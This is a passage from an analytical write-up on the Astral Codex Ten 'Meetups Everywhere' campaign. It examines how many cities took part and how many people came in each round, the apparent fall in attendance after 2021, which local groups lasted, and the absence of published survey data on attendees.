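| Spring 2024 | "over eighty" stated, probably at least twice that | range: one person to over 100 |
| Fall 2024 | 171 stated | no total |
| Spring 2025 | over 180 stated | range: one person to about 200 |
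| Fall 2025 | over 180 stated | no total |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 stated | no total |
| Fall 2026 | no announcement found | – |

The fall rounds peaked at 205 cities in 2022. The number fell to 183 in 2023 and to 171 in *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024), then recovered a little. The fall 2025 figure was probably below 200, because in the comments on *Meetup Month*, a LessWrong post apparently from that fall, Crossman was still accepting late entries for October and called the occasion a good excuse to "try and get to two hundred".

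The sudden jump in the stated spring figures, from over eighty cities in 2024 to over 180 in 2025, is probably an artifact of copied wording. Alexander (2023), in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2023*, announced meetups in "over eighty cities", and *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) has the same phrase. But the 2024 list has 56 cities by the time it reaches Athens, with the rest of Europe and all of the Americas still to come.

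Comparing the neighboring fall rounds gives a rough idea of the true number. The lists cover Africa and the Middle East, Asia-Pacific, and then Europe by country, in that order. As far as Bremen, Germany, the fall 2023 list has 36 cities, the spring 2024 list has 45 and the fall 2024 list has 46. If the rest of the spring list was in proportion, it had roughly 170 to 230 cities, so the spring round had already caught up with the fall one.

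The title of the spring 2022 post also understates the number of cities listed. Calgary is the seventieth, and the alphabetical list of North American cities is only up to C at that point. The post invited readers to keep adding cities.

"Over a hundred and eighty" may also be becoming a stock phrase. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2025* (2025) uses it first, and the next two announcements repeat it. Counting each list as far as Bremen gives 49 for fall 2025 and 53 for spring 2026, so the latest round was probably about as large as the one before, or slightly larger. This is weak evidence, since the count covers less than a third of each list.

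A search found no announcement for fall 2026, but there may have been a round anyway. In August the group in Northampton, Massachusetts, still described the campaign as twice-yearly.

### How many people came

The attendance sheet lists turnout by city, while the calls for organizers give only the extremes. According to *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024), the previous round's meetups ranged from one person to over a hundred. A year later, Astral Codex Ten put the largest spring 2025 meetup at around two hundred people, without naming the city. That is well above the 140 people in Boston in 2019.

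These ranges are rough. The 2021 call gave the smallest meetup of 2019 as one person in Medellín, although Montreal had reported none. Since 2021, the calls have used almost the same sentence to say that big American cities get the most people and non-English-speaking countries the fewest, so it isn't a new finding each time. A French reader looked at the numbers in 2024 and found that meetups in France outside Paris averaged about two people.

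A few hosts have given their own figures. Hong Kong had 12 or 13 people in 2023. In Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, the advertised meetups had attracted 8 to 15 by 2022. Northampton had 12 people at its first meetup in 2018. It now usually gets four to six and occasionally seven or eight, especially during the advertised rounds. Outside the biggest cities, the numbers look much like those of 2019, when a typical meetup had about eight people. But hosts with a group worth describing are more likely to mention its size.

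In spring 2024 a reader suggested dividing each city's population by its attendance to measure its "ACX-ness". Crossman, who had been trying to solve a version of this problem, said that English-speaking college towns and tech centres tend to do well, but that people are more likely to travel from farther away to meetups in smaller cities. This makes it unclear which population to use.

His best example is Cavendish, Vermont, a town of about 1,400 people where about ten attended. He said it completely threw off his estimates. At the same rate, New York would get about 60,000. Crossman planned to attend the Cavendish meetup in fall 2023, so if the figure comes from that meetup, Crossman may have been one of the ten.

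At the other extreme, nobody had come to any of the Baghdad host's three meetups by fall 2024. The fall announcements of 2022, 2023 and 2024 all named the city in their opening lines to show how far the meetups had spread. The spring 2024 meetup in Norfolk, Virginia, was called off because of rain and a lack of RSVPs. The host in Abuja, Nigeria, asked for RSVPs that spring because he had "ended up eating all the food last time".

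The mix of cities also affects any worldwide average. The part of the list before Bremen, which is mostly outside the English-speaking world, grew by almost half between fall 2023 and spring 2026, while the stated totals barely changed. If turnout is lowest in those countries, average attendance could have fallen even if attendance held steady in every city.

### The decline after 2021

When Crossman linked to the attendance sheet in that spring 2024 discussion, the reader was surprised to see a downward trend in some cities. Crossman replied that the 2023 numbers were lower than the 2021 numbers "almost across the board", especially in the cities with the biggest groups. He was comparing the same cities in both years, so a change in the mix of cities can't explain the drop.

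He gave New York as an example, saying "it's half the size every year since 2021". If 100 people came in 2021, this could mean that about 50 came in each of the next two years, or that 50 came the next year and 25 the year after. The first reading seems more natural because it involves a single drop after an unusual year, rather than a group that keeps shrinking until it disappears.

Crossman's favorite explanation was that people had missed seeing each other during the pandemic in 2020, turned out in large numbers in 2021, and then lost some of their excitement. His second was that Mingyuan had been better than he was at most of the coordinator's job, and that a lot of skill had been lost in the handover. He also thought Alexander's presence at the New York meetup in 2021 had probably boosted attendance.

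The handover came too late to explain New York's first drop. Mingyuan coordinated both rounds in 2022 and didn't leave until January 2023, but by Crossman's account New York's attendance had already halved in 2022. The handover could have contributed to a further decline in 2023, when the fall list had fewer cities. But the spring list seems to have grown a great deal under Crossman. The reader he was talking to didn't think he was doing worse than his predecessor, and had seen more public activity from him.

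Alexander's absence could account for all of New York's drop. In 2019, turnout was 6.1 times usual attendance at the meetups he visited and 1.6 times elsewhere. A city that went from the first multiple to the second would lose about three-quarters of its turnout. That is an upper limit on the effect of his absence, because the 2019 gap also reflects extra publicity and the choice of cities, but it is well above the half that New York lost. His tour would also explain why the biggest groups shrank the most, as his four American stops in 2021 were Berkeley, Boston, New York and Washington.

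It can't explain a decline in nearly every city, since he planned to visit only about 15 of the 170. Berkeley would be a useful test because he has planned to attend its meetup every fall since 2021. If attendance fell there too, something else contributed to the decline.

The remaining explanation is the rebound after the pandemic, which fits both the timing and the breadth of the decline. It is a little surprising that so many people came to a round with so many precautions, but many of them had had few other chances to meet anyone. If this explanation is right, 2021 was the exception and attendance was back to about its 2019 level by 2023. Comparing the same cities in 2019 and 2023 would test this, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

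Another possible cause, which Crossman didn't mention in the discussion, is the spring round. From 2022, someone who wanted to go to one big meetup a year had two to choose from. If a third of a city's fall crowd switched to spring, fall turnout would drop by a third without the group losing anybody. This would affect almost every city and would begin in the right year. Checking it would require a count of the different people who came over a whole year, which can't be worked out from headcounts at single meetups.

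Later figures don't show whether the decline continued. The meetup of about 200 people in spring 2025 suggests that at least one of the largest groups was doing well, but it may have been an exceptional event, and it isn't evidence about other cities.

### Groups that lasted

The campaign is also meant to start groups that keep meeting. The post *Consider participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports interviews with many existing groups for effective altruists, rationalists and readers of the blog. Many of them got going in one of these rounds, often because enough people came for the first time. The post gives no count, and interviews with surviving groups can't show how many others failed.

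Sofia is the clearest success. In 2021 the host wasn't certain that there was another reader in Bulgaria. A year later, a group that traced its start to that meetup was holding monthly discussions of a blog post, story or book, with six to eight people attending out of a pool of 13. Sofia had a different host by fall 2023 and was still on the list in spring 2026.

The group in Bellingham, Washington, also grew out of the 2021 round, though less directly. The 2021 meetup took place before the group existed, but with mostly the same people. Not counting that one, the spring 2022 meetup was only the group's second. Tokyo's group has met monthly since about the time of the 2021 round, but it is unclear from its listings whether the round started it. In Bremen, attendees of the spring 2023 meetup decided to meet regularly, and by fall the group had, in the host's words, "grown from two to four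 people!"

About 20 of the first 78 entries in the spring 2022 list describe a group that meets regularly. Some groups were much older than the campaign's revival, such as Sydney's, which had met monthly since 2014. But other groups became less active. Brisbane's used to meet monthly but by fall 2022 met only for the advertised rounds, and in 2024 the host in Jakarta wrote that the group there was inactive.

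Cities tend to stay on the list. The 12 European cities listed from Vienna to Berlin in the 2021 announcement all appear again in fall 2025, spring 2026 or both. Only Copenhagen, Helsinki and Prague still had the same contact person, so in most of these cities someone else had taken over.

A city can also reappear even if its original group did not survive. Nantes, France, was one of the 12, but its host in fall 2025 thought there had been no meetups there before, at least recently. Counting the cities that reappear therefore overstates the number of lasting groups. The number of groups founded since 2021 that still meet is unknown.

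The best recent estimate is for the United States. During the spring 2026 round, Crossman counted 31 states with an advertised meetup and thought that a little over twenty had meetups more often than twice a year. So in roughly a third of those states, the advertised rounds may be the only meetups. He warned that he sometimes misses meetups planned in places such as WhatsApp groups. The estimate also counts states rather than groups, so a state with five active groups counts the same as a state with one.

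### Surveys of attendees

Attendees have had their own survey since at least spring 2024, but no results seem to be public. Crossman said that spring that one of his main reasons for sending out a survey after the meetups was to answer questions about turnout. He hoped to turn his work on city size into a blog post, but had "no timeline" and told the reader to go ahead and publish first. Neither appears to have published anything on it.

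As a result, there are no published figures on the age or gender of attendees since 2021, on how they found the blog, or on how many were at their first meetup. The only gender data still seem to come from five meetups in 2017. The blog's reader surveys and LessWrong's community census are poor substitutes unless they include a question about meetup attendance and list attendees' answers separately. Alexander faced this problem in 2021, when he had to assume that attendees would be about as likely to be vaccinated as his readers in general.

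The announcements still have a welcoming line like the one Alexander recommended in 2019, and it now invites even people who "hate ACX and everything it stands for". Crossman wrote in fall 2024 that, as far as he could tell, the line persuades undecided people to come, and that they have a good time and enrich the local group. He drafted a footnote explaining that local organizers can still ban people, but left it out because he hadn't heard of any banned person trying to use the line to get in, and he didn't want to discourage anxious readers from going to their first meetup.
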